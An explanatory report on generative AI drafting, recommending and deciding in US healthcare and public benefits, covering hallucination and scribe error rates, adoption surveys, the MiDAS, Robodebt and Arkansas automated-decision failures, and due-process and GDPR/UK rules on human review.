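# Generative AI in healthcare and public benefits: which uses are acceptable with human review, and which decisions should not be automated

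## Drafting, recommending and deciding: the uses in question

Generative AI is software, usually built on a large language model, that produces new text or speech from a prompt and source material. In the United States, doctors use it to draft visit notes and replies to patients, hospitals use it in billing, and state benefit agencies use it to pull figures from documents and answer applicants' questions. A person usually checks the result before it affects anyone. Some software recommends an outcome for a patient or claimant, or decides the outcome without a person judging the case. The importance of these differences depends partly on how often the software is wrong and how easily a reader can spot its errors.

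### How a language model produces text

In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. To answer a prompt, it computes which words are likely to come next, adds one and repeats. No label in that first stage marks a statement as true or false, as OpenAI explained in its post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), so the model can only approximate fluent language. Large models rarely misspell, because spelling follows regular patterns, but a model that lacks a stranger's birthday can't work it out from patterns and will often produce a plausible date. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a colleague's doctoral dissertation, they got three different titles, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible but false statements hallucinations. The technical paper behind OpenAI's post, which has the same title,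 shows that training would lead to some errors even if the training text contained none.

Testing adds to the problem because developers mostly rank models by the share of questions they answer correctly, which rewards guessing over saying "I don't know". On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini model declined to answer 1% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time, yet it answered nearly as many questions correctly (22%, against 24% for o4-mini). Models can therefore invent much less when they decline to answer more often. In a medical note, though, holding back can leave facts out of the record.

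Omissions also arise because whoever writes a note must choose what to include. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in clinical documentation, separates transcription, which should be faithful to what people said, from writing the record, which requires judging what is relevant and what is safe to omit. AI-drafted notes read fluently even when they omit or invent enough to change a patient's treatment.

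In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report on a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. Physicians checked 356 draft notes from their own visits and found omissions in 18% and invented content in 11.5%. One draft gave a patient diabetes that the patient did not have. Another left out the patient's account of weight loss and fatigue. The physicians judged that 5.3% of the drafts contained an error that posed a serious risk if nobody corrected it. The exact rates will not carry over to other clinics, because the physicians were volunteers rating their own visits and the tools may have changed since 2024. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues that found lower rates, with 1.47% invented and 3.45% omitted across 12,999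 sentences. Those rates are per sentence, and a note contains many sentences, so they are not directly comparable with the per-draft rates from Davis.

### One patient visit

Suppose a man sees his doctor because he is tired and losing weight. Before he arrives, software can summarise his chart. During the visit, a tool called an ambient scribe transcribes the conversation and drafts the clinical note. The doctor reads, corrects and signs the draft, which then enters the patient's record.

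Next, the doctor orders a blood test or scan, writes a prescription, or makes a referral. At this stage, software can list possible diagnoses or propose a treatment, which the doctor accepts or rejects. It can also draft the patient's instructions for home, translate them, and prepare a reply if the patient later writes with a question.

To get paid, the clinic turns the note into billing codes. Some treatments also need prior authorization, which means the insurer must agree to pay before the care is given. Generative AI can suggest the codes, write the authorization request, and draft an appeal if the insurer refuses. HIT Consultant (2026) cites a survey in which 37% of health systems used generative AI in the revenue cycle, the work from billing to payment, and 45% applied AI to work on refused claims. The insurer's software can sort the request, recommend an answer or issue one. A refusal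 is an adverse action, meaning a decision that denies, reduces or ends a benefit, coverage or care.

An early mistake can affect later steps. If the scribe leaves out the weight loss and the doctor doesn't notice, the insurer's reviewer, who never heard the conversation, may receive a request for a scan with no reason for it in the note.

### One benefit claim

Suppose a woman with a part-time job applies for SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps low-income households buy food. A chatbot on the agency's website can answer her questions while she fills in the application. The agency must then verify what she has written, so she uploads her pay stubs.

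*AI in Medicaid*, from the National Conference of State Legislatures, notes that caseworkers often re-enter the same client data by hand at this step, which is slow and causes errors. *AI-Powered SNAP Modernization* (2024), from the American Public Human Services Association, which represents state and local agencies, sketches an alternative. Software would recognise a pay stub, extract the amount, date, pay frequency and earner's name, and load them into the eligibility system for a worker to review. It could also turn the applicant's interview into case notes, so that the worker confirms entries instead of typing them.

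The next step is the eligibility determination, the formal decision on whether the applicant qualifies for the benefit and for how much. A caseworker who is unsure of a rule can ask a staff chatbot to find the relevant passage in the policy manual. The agency then sends the applicant a notice of the decision, and she can appeal if she thinks it is wrong. AI can draft the notice in plain language or transcribe the appeal hearing.

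The time to catch an error can be short. If a state finds from other programs' data that someone no longer qualifies for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, it must send a termination notice at least 10 days before closing the case. Brooks, Tolbert and colleagues (2026) found in *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies* that only nine states gave people 30 days or more to respond.

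### Four levels of use

Each step in the two stories can leave more or less to the software. Four levels cover the range.

| Level | What the person does before the output takes effect | Health care | Public benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Reads the text, then adopts or changes it | A scribe drafts a visit note for the doctor | Software copies wages from a pay stub into a form for the caseworker |
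| Recommendation | Judges the case, with a proposed outcome in view | Software proposes a diagnosis or treatment | Software proposes that a household's benefit be cut |
| Decision with human sign-off | Approves or stops an outcome that the software has worked out | Software prepares a refusal of payment, and an insurer's physician approves it | Software prepares a finding of ineligibility, and a caseworker releases it |
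| Automated decision | Nothing | An insurer's software refuses payment and sends the letter | A system closes a case because no renewal form has arrived |

The levels describe what people do, so the same program can be at different levels in different offices. Michigan's human services department has an AI tool that helps staff review SNAP cases line by line before the state pays, according to Daily Press' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). If such a tool only shows the recorded wages next to the pay stub, it produces a draft. If it proposes a different payment, it makes a recommendation, and the caseworker starts from the software's answer.

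Sign-off is the least stable of the four. Human review here means that a person checks an AI output before it takes effect, with the information, time and authority to change it. A caseworker who releases a hundred findings without opening the files has not judged any of the cases, so those findings are automated decisions, whatever the procedure manual calls them. Drafts can also go through without review. Taylor and colleagues had editing data for 960 of the Davis notes, and physicians had changed nothing in 14.9% of them. Some of those notes were presumably correct as they stood, but the editing data cannot show whether a physician read an unchanged note and agreed with it or signed it unread.

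### Generative AI and older automation

Computers calculated benefits long before language models existed. APHSA's paper distinguishes ordinary automation, in which programmers write the rules into the system, from AI, which completes a task without being given explicit rules. Benefit calculations, automatically filled notices and overnight batch jobs are ordinary automation. Robotic process automation is even simpler, with a program doing the clicking that a worker would otherwise do, for example to sort returned mail. When APHSA surveyed the field in early 2024, it found very little AI in SNAP case processing and a fair amount of the older kinds of automation.

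Some of these older systems, which don't use language models, already make automated decisions. In ex parte renewals, Medicaid agencies renew a person's coverage using data they already hold, without asking for documents. Brooks and colleagues found that in 44 states, the eligibility system also closes a case on or shortly after the renewal date if the renewal information has not arrived. This can cut off someone whose form the agency has received but not yet processed. To prevent that, 38 states now flag incoming documents and hold those cases back from closure.

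Hospitals also use predictive AI, which is older than generative AI and estimates, for example, how likely a patient is to return after discharge. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used it in 2024. Figures for "AI in hospitals" often combine predictive and generative tools.

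The technical difference affects which tool suits which job. A rule-based calculator always gives the same answer for the same facts, and an auditor can trace that answer to a rule. A language model may change the wording or substance of its answer each time, as the chatbot did with the dissertation. StateScoop reported that Jenn Thom of Code for America, a non-profit that works on government technology, told a webinar that generative AI is the wrong choice for getting a single exact figure, such as an account balance, from a structured source. She considered it suitable for other uses if the agency monitors its performance over time.

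A sensible system would use generative AI to read messy documents and a rules-based calculator to compute the benefit. Errors in reading can still affect the calculation. If the AI mistakes a two-week pay stub for a weekly one, the applicant's recorded income doubles, and the calculator will compute the wrong benefit even though it applies the rules correctly.

### How many clinicians and states use it

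Estimates of how many physicians use AI vary with the question asked. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February 2026, gives a headline figure of 81% for "any awareness or use", which includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. In the same survey, 72% had at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. TechTarget's *Survey* gives 63% in January 2026 among 3,151 members of Doximity, an online network for doctors, up from 47% the previous April.

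The AMA's breakdown by task is more useful for sorting:

| Use in the physician's practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
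| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Most of this use is drafting and looking things up. Assistive diagnosis, the clearest case of a recommendation, comes last, though 17% of physicians, roughly one in six, use AI for it. A later survey suggests that this mix of uses may be changing. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in November that use had surged during the year and that many physicians used AI in making clinical decisions.

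A hospital can adopt an AI tool without most of its clinicians using it. TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools* reported that 62.6% of hospitals using Epic's records software had adopted ambient AI by June 2025. But HealthDay's *AI Scribe Use Modestly Reduces Clinical Documentation Time* (2026) describes a study of 8,581 outpatient clinicians at five academic institutions, in which only 21% had taken up an AI scribe.

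States are further behind. Brooks and colleagues surveyed Medicaid officials in early 2026, and 22 of the 50 agencies that answered (49 states and the District of Columbia) used AI. Fifteen used it in eligibility and enrollment. Of these, seven used it to help workers find policy, five to extract data from documents, and two to transcribe caseworkers' notes and hearings. Fourteen agencies used it to assist the public, nearly always through a website chatbot. Across state government, Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Analysis* (2026) found that nearly every state had run an AI pilot, mostly of generative tools for staff. It rated only 11 states "established" in putting AI into regular operation and none "advanced". Seven had reached "established" in measuring what the tools achieve.

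### Why states are adopting now

Much of the current pressure on benefit agencies comes from H.R. 1, the federal budget law of July 2025 also known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which makes payment errors expensive. From October 1, 2027, most states must pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits for the first time. The first year's share depends on the state's error rate for fiscal year 2025 or 2026, a rate that counts both overpayments and underpayments, as CBPP's *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* explains. The law also raises the states' share of administrative costs from 50% to 75%, so checking cases by hand costs them more.

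Maryland's error rate was 13.64% in fiscal year 2024, and the new charges begin above 6%. At that rate the state could owe 15% of its $1.6 billion in annual benefits, or up to $240 million a year, according to Southern Maryland Chronicle's *State eyes AI for benefits efficiency* (2026). Maryland is now leading a group that builds open-source AI tools for verification. Michigan's department presented its case-reading tool to legislators as part of its response to the same law. Fiscal year 2026 ended on September 30, so a state that installs a tool now can lower only its bills for later years.

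Medicaid's workload will grow from January 1, 2027, when 43 states must check that certain adults are working, studying, volunteering or exempt, both when they apply and at least every six months afterwards. *An Early Look at Policy Decisions as States Get Ready* (Tolbert, Diana and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to state officials, existing data might be enough to verify 60% to 80% of current enrollees. The rest will need other proof, which staff or software must review. Six states intended to use AI to process documents, match data or support staff, and many others were still considering it. *States continue to explore solutions to federal rule changes* (Route Fifty, 2026) quotes a health policy specialist on the "significant burden" of rebuilding eligibility systems in time.

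Some states are looking beyond document processing. Florida lawmakers included money in the state's 2027 budget for an AI system that checks SNAP eligibility, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*. The deadlines give agencies a reason to buy such tools quickly but little time to test them. Officials in Tolbert and colleagues' focus groups worried that many of the new products were untested and might not work as described.

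## Why automated decisions call for more caution than drafts

A faulty draft does harm only if someone adopts it, whereas a faulty automated decision takes effect by itself, and the person affected may find out only when their payments stop. Government systems in Michigan, Australia and Arkansas have shown the harm this can do on a large scale. Those systems applied fixed rules to data about people and did not use generative AI, so they are evidence about letting software decide, and only some of their lessons apply to language models.

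### Three systems that took the decision from staff

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor had found that it might be missing millions of dollars in overpayments. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) traces the agency's new fraud-detection software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to these money troubles. MiDAS opened to claimants in October 2013.

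In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how MiDAS worked, and the judge called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' wage records and sent a questionnaire when the two differed. If the claimant didn't answer within 10 days, or 14 for people who used paper mail, it recorded deliberate fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even when the claimant indicated that any false statement was unintentional. MiDAS then issued the notices and demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. If the claimant neither appealed nor paid, the state took tax refunds and wages.

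The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, 22 months after the launch, when staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often. Reviewing the old cases took two more years. A class action then won a further $20 million for about 3,000 people, in a settlement that a court approved only in January 2024. The State of Michigan (2022) explained when it announced the settlement that an earlier ruling had excluded from the class anyone from whom the state first took money before March 9, 2015.

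Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare. Services Australia, the agency responsible, dates the pilot to early 2015. When a person's reported income did not match tax records, the agency calculated some debts by averaging the income in those records. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains that this assumed steady earnings all year, which is unlikely for students and for many people who don't work standard full-time hours. A student who earned A$5,200 in a year, all of it over the summer, would appear to earn A$100 every week, including weeks when she truthfully reported no income.

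*Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for a public inquiry, estimated that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that A$1.76 billion was recovered, but this appears to be the total debt raised, because the same article says the government agreed in 2020 to repay just over A$720 million.

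Robodebt had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government continued it until November 2019, according to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The government later reduced to zero every debt based on income averaging. In June 2026 a court approved another settlement, which took the total cost above A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

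Arkansas's Attendant Care program, part of Medicaid, provided help at home for people with profound physical disabilities. Nurses assessed how much help each person needed until the state replaced their assessments with an algorithm. Recipients sued, alleging that the switch had cut their hours by 43% on average (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2017). Osman, Paul and Weil, who campaign against such systems, write in *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare* (2025) that the 2016 rollout cut hours for nearly half the people on the program. A court temporarily blocked the cuts, and the state's supreme court upheld that order in November 2017.

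### How often MiDAS was wrong

Published error rates for MiDAS range from 93% to about 70% because they cover different groups of cases. The higher figure comes from a first review that the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency conducted with the US Department of Labor in 2016. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the reviewers found no fraud in 20,965 of the 22,427 findings they examined. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives results for all the cases that nobody had appealed.

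| Fraud findings reviewed | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First batch, decided by computer | 22,427 | 93% |
| All unappealed cases decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Unappealed cases that the computer flagged and staff then handled | 22,589 | 44% |
| All unappealed cases | 62,784 | about 70% |

The last row combines the two above it and matches the "about 70 percent" of nearly 63,000 cases in Fast Company. Some accounts, including a case summary in Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), attribute the 93% figure to Michigan's Auditor General. The auditor's February 2016 report contained a different figure. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings appealed to them.

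"Wrong" here means wrong about fraud. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. The figures therefore show that the software penalised people for an intent to mislead that its programming could not establish, but not that 70% of the accused had been eligible all along.

### Harm that a refund does not repair

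In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He appealed on time through its website, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it accepted that he had been eligible and had concealed nothing, and it later returned the money. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) recounts his case, which is one of the milder ones. Carr describes claimants who lost homes to foreclosure, went bankrupt and were still failing credit checks years later. Australia's inquiry linked Robodebt to at least three suicides. The Arkansas courts found that losing care hours would cause irreparable harm. Restoring those hours later does not give a disabled person the help they needed getting out of bed in the meantime.

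The severity of the harm is a reason to check adverse actions before they take effect, whether software or a caseworker prepares them, because a wrong decision by either can do the same damage. This reason applies much less to approvals. If a system wrongly renews someone's coverage, the state loses money but the patient keeps her doctor. An approval can still harm the claimant, though, if the agency later charges her for its own mistake. FOX 17 reported that MiDAS approved and paid benefits, then reversed those approvals and demanded the money back with penalties.

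### One fault, thousands of cases

When software misapplies a rule, the error affects everyone, not just one caseworker's cases. Michigan's system had the same flaw as Robodebt. A consultant had advised the agency that, if neither the employer nor the claimant supplied credible details, it should spread the worker's earnings evenly over a period. The Department of Labor later disallowed using this method to show that someone had worked in a particular week.

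Successful appeals did little to stop either kind of error. Osman and colleagues point out that when one person wins a hearing over home-care hours, the algorithm stays the same and the next person has to appeal too. In Australia, tribunals ruled against income averaging many times while the scheme continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

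Staff can also repeat a bad rule. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on cases that staff had handled, found that 72% of the reversals involved wages averaged over a quarter. Staff had added little protection in those cases because they were following the same policy as the computer. Publishing the rule in advance may help more. Missouri released a draft of its home-care algorithm in 2018, and outside auditors projected that it would cut off more than half of the people then receiving care. The final version removed far fewer.

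Drafting tools also repeat their faults. If an ambient scribe tends to drop symptoms patients mention in passing, it will do so in every clinic that uses it. But each draft goes to a doctor who was in the room and may remember what the patient said. That protection weakens if the doctor trusts the text over her own memory, a form of automation bias.

### Accusations that people could not answer

Patti Jo Cahoo had stopped collecting benefits in 2013. The following year the agency posted a fraud questionnaire to her online account and sent her an email telling her to check the account. She said she never saw the questionnaire, though she admitted to deleting some of the agency's emails. In May 2015 the agency recorded fraud because she had not replied, and charged her $34,475, including $28,380 in penalties. One notice said the agency considered her overpaid because she had quit her job voluntarily,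 but neither that notice nor a second one explained why the agency thought she had lied.

A claimant can't rebut a reason that nobody gives her, and trade secrecy can keep that reason from her lawyer too. Osman and colleagues asked every state for records on its home-care algorithms, and four refused because of the commercial interests of the companies that built the algorithms.

Both MiDAS and Robodebt also shifted the burden of proof. Agencies routinely and fairly ask applicants to prove that they qualify, but that differs from treating a missing answer as proof of fraud, or a mismatch in records as proof of debt. Self-Employed Australia quotes the royal commission's comment on legal advice that took this approach. The advice seemed to be based on the idea that if averaging produced a debt, the recipient must have failed to report a change in income. The commission called this "an extraordinary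 assumption". Michigan's reviewers moved the burden back by dropping findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers often would not do.

Sometimes the decisive fact was not in the file. In 15% of the reversals in Michigan's interim report, staff contacted the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5%, the information reached the agency after the decision. A person reading the same file at the same moment would have made the same mistake. Human review helps in these cases only if the reviewer has time to call the claimant.

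### Medicaid denials in 2026, and who answers for them

Michigan is again facing complaints about its software, this time over Medicaid. KFF Health News' *'I just wanted to give up'*, published in July 2026, describes Marie Noon, a disabled woman who applied in August 2025 through a program for disabled adults who work. The state's eligibility system, Bridges, did not register her as disabled, and the state refused her for earning too much. She paid hundreds of dollars for her medicines before a lawyer helped her overturn the refusal. The lawyer thinks the state already had the information it needed. KFF Health News concluded that Bridges had wrongly denied coverage to disabled people or steered them into more limited benefits.

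Deloitte, the consulting firm that operates the system, said it had found "no system anomalies causing routine denials" for people with disabilities. The state said it knew of no widespread problem. The investigation draws on documents and interviews about particular patients, so it is better evidence that such errors happen than of how common they are. In Tennessee, which also uses a system built by Deloitte, a federal judge ruled for Medicaid recipients in 2024, finding that the state had violated federal law and the Constitution.

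When the earlier investigations by KFF Health News found errors, a Deloitte executive replied that states own the technology and decide the policies. The companies behind MiDAS made much the same argument. The one that wrote the code said the agency controlled the rules. The other had advised that the software should only recommend decisions for an examiner to review, but the agency did not take that advice. According to a later ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, a senior manager at the agency said that nobody listened to his objections to the rules for finding fraud. The head of collections had no power to stop collecting, and when claimants called her unit to dispute a finding, staff told them to hang up and dial another number.

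The state also gained financially from the accusations. Its fund of penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and legislators used $10 million of it to help balance the budget.

The state eventually paid claimants over MiDAS, but they had no official who knew their case and could correct it before they lost the money. A doctor who signs an AI-drafted note is at least a known person who can amend it.

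### Notice and a hearing

The US Constitution forbids the government to take property without due process of law, and courts treat benefits a person is entitled to as property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a welfare agency must give a recipient notice of its reasons and a hearing before it stops her payments. At the hearing, she must be able to present her own evidence and question hostile witnesses before an impartial decision-maker. The Court reasoned that an eligible person who loses welfare may have nothing to live on while she waits for an appeal.

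*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) gave courts a way to decide how much process other situations require. They weigh three factors:

1. how much the person stands to lose
2. how likely the current procedure is to take it wrongly, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

The case concerned Social Security disability benefits, and the Court allowed the agency to stop payments before a full hearing. Eligibility did not depend on being poor, and the agency based its decisions largely on medical reports, which the Court considered fairly reliable.

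The first factor weighs against an automated cut to food benefits, because the household may have no savings. On the second factor, a court would want evidence like Michigan's on how often the system errs and how many of those errors a phone call would catch. The test does not apply to a draft letter until the agency acts on the letter, because a draft takes nothing from anyone.

Neither case requires a human to make the first decision. A federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that the conduct alleged in the MiDAS suit, if true, violated a clearly established right to a hearing, and that the use of a computer did not change the analysis. The Department of Labor had gone further in September 2015, when it told Michigan that under the department's rules for unemployment insurance, a fraud determination "may not be made by an automated system".

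The constitutional protection also has gaps, because *Goldberg* most clearly protects people who are still receiving payments. By 2023 only four individual plaintiffs remained in the federal case, and each had stopped receiving benefits before the agency accused them. The appeals court's opinion, FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, notes that they had several chances to appeal before the state took any money, months or years later. No earlier case clearly covered that situation, so the court granted two supervisors immunity without deciding whether the notices were lawful.

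### Human decisions are also slow and often wrong

The people MiDAS replaced had not done the job well. Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011) reports that the agency's failures to catch overpayments and fraud during the recession had cost an estimated $260 million. Taking the computer out of fraud decisions did not solve everything either. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed the agency's decision in 41% of all cases on appeal. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and hearings often bring out new facts, so the error rate across all decisions was probably lower.

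Wrongful refusals can be harder to see than wrongful payments. Daily Press notes that the SNAP payment error rate, which now determines what states must pay, does not count eligible households that the state turned away. The federal government measures denials separately, but it also counts a correct refusal as an error if the notice was faulty, so we can't use that measure to determine what share of refused households qualified.

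Delaying a payment can hurt a claimant as much as refusing it. Michigan Capitol Confidential, a think tank's news outlet, cites a state audit of unemployment claims during and after the pandemic. In December 2022, the agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had made no payments on nearly 80% of them. Some of those claims were surely fraudulent, but honest claimants among the unpaid went without money just as if the agency had refused them. The same audit found that the agency had closed most of its fraud investigations, partly because of rules in MiDAS.

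Software is also easier to audit and repair. MiDAS marked each automatic step with the word "batch". An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided the case of Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff. But the log had "batch" beside steps that ran between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. and took several seconds in total. Paper files would probably not have exposed that. Once an agency finds a fault in its software, it can correct the rule for everyone and search for past victims, which is much harder when hundreds of caseworkers have each made their own mistakes.

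These are good reasons to automate approvals and let software clear simple cases quickly, but weaker reasons to automate refusals. Michigan's reviewers reversed 85% of the computer's findings and 44% of those that staff had handled. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so staff involvement may not explain the whole gap. But even a 44% reversal rate is terrible, which suggests that adding a person to a bad process is not enough to fix it.

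### What changes with a language model

Most of these problems came from how agencies used the output, so they would remain if a language model replaced the fixed rules. An eligible person would still lose money before anyone had checked, and facts that nobody recorded would still be missing. A language model may make the problem of missing facts worse by inventing plausible ones.

Michigan's reviewers could look for every case with averaged wages. A language model may also have a bias that affects thousands of people, but because its answers vary, there may be no single rule to search for.

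Language models would handle claimants' written explanations better than MiDAS, which relied on the boxes they ticked. A model could summarise a claimant's own account of her mistake for an examiner and write a clearer notice. However, a fluent reason that a model writes after the fact may not be what led to the result, and the claimant could waste her appeal arguing against it.

Michigan's SNAP case-reading tool runs on Google's Vertex AI, a platform that includes generative models. The tool flags discrepancies, and staff remain responsible for all decisions, a spokeswoman said in a story carried by Daily Press. In the same story, law professor Michele Gilman warned that real fraud is rare, which makes false alarms common. Suppose 20 of 1,000 households have committed fraud, and a tool catches 18 of them but also flags 5% of the honest households. It will wrongly flag 49 households. A caseworker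 who calls each flagged household can clear most of those 49 in an afternoon or two, whereas a system that sends a fraud notice for each flag will accuse them all.

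## Legal tests for when a draft counts as a decision

*Goldberg* and *Mathews* apply whether a clerk or a computer made the decision. Four newer sets of rules impose duties that depend on how much the software contributed to it: Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the UK provisions that replaced it in the UK, the EU's AI Act, and a memo from the White House budget office. Their wording differs, so one can cover a use that another does not.

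Suppose a woman claims a disability benefit, and a language model summarises her 200-page medical file, ending with "likely ineligible". The officer who formally decides the case has full power to disagree, but reads only the summary and signs a refusal after 40 seconds.

### "Solely" automated: the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that the article remains in force in the EU. Refusing a benefit plainly has a legal effect, so the difficulty is deciding whether the refusal was based "solely" on automated processing.

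The EU's data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that a token human gesture does not take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. In their view, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes processing as automated "where it is carried out without human intervention". Read literally, that description would let a single signature take a refusal outside Article 22, but the guidelines reject such a reading.

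The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German company whose credit scores were at issue. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA about the data behind it. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

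The Court said that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision is solely automated, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's computers produced the score automatically, and the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court concluded that when a score "plays a determining role" in granting credit, producing the score is itself the decision. Anything a bank employee does after that does not count as human involvement in the decision.

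The judges also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally lacks the information.

The ruling depends heavily on how people use the score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, pointed out that the Court relied on the German court's account of the banks' behaviour. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the case then went back to Germany to establish whether the scores had in fact played a determining role.

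How the ruling applies within a single organisation is also less certain, because the Court tied its argument about a gap in legal protection to a situation with three parties. A benefits office that runs its own model both produces the label and refuses the claim, so it cannot argue that someone else holds the explanation. A later court might limit SCHUFA to three-party cases for that reason. But an office can also treat a label as preparatory while letting it determine the outcome, which is the evasion the Court was worried about.

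The disability refusal therefore probably comes under Article 22, for either of two reasons. First, the officer's signature was a token gesture, which makes the refusal solely automated. Second, if officers refuse nearly everyone the model labels "likely ineligible", the label may be the decision, even when an officer spent an hour on the case. High agreement alone does not prove that officers rely on the label, since an accurate label would often match a careful officer's own conclusion. The office could test for reliance by hiding the label from some officers and comparing their refusals with everyone else's.

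Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so the claimant does not have to invoke it. It does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. For sensitive data such as health records, the agency also needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Someone who needs the money is hardly free to withhold consent, so in practice a benefits agency would need legislation.

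### "Meaningful human involvement": the UK

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate someone's health, reliability or other traits.

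The Act does not explain "meaningful". The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), does so in draft guidance. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (the initials stand for automated decision-making), the reviewer should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
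- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects human review in every case. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The review must happen before the agency applies the decision to the person, and the agency should keep a record of the review. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement.

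Our officer had the authority to change the outcome but did not consider the medical evidence. She is close to what the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* calls a "rubber stamp". But the guidance sets no minimum time, and 40 seconds might be enough if the refusal depended on one fact visible on the screen, such as the claimant's age. Judging how far an illness limits someone's daily life usually takes longer.

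The Act changed the rules for solely automated decisions more than the test for what counts as one. The old law prohibited these decisions unless an exception applied, whereas the new law permits most of them if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. While the Act was still a bill, the legal charity Public Law Project objected that it would remove the existing right against such decisions except where they use sensitive data. The new safeguards can also come after a claim is refused, when the claimant may already be short of money for rent.

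Because a disability file contains health data, this claimant keeps most of the older protection. Unless she gives explicit consent, the department can fully automate the decision only if the law requires or authorises it, or a contract makes it necessary, and there is a substantial public interest. The department may already have much of the legal authority it needs, since section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions for which an official is responsible. A claim that depended only on wages would not need to meet these extra conditions.

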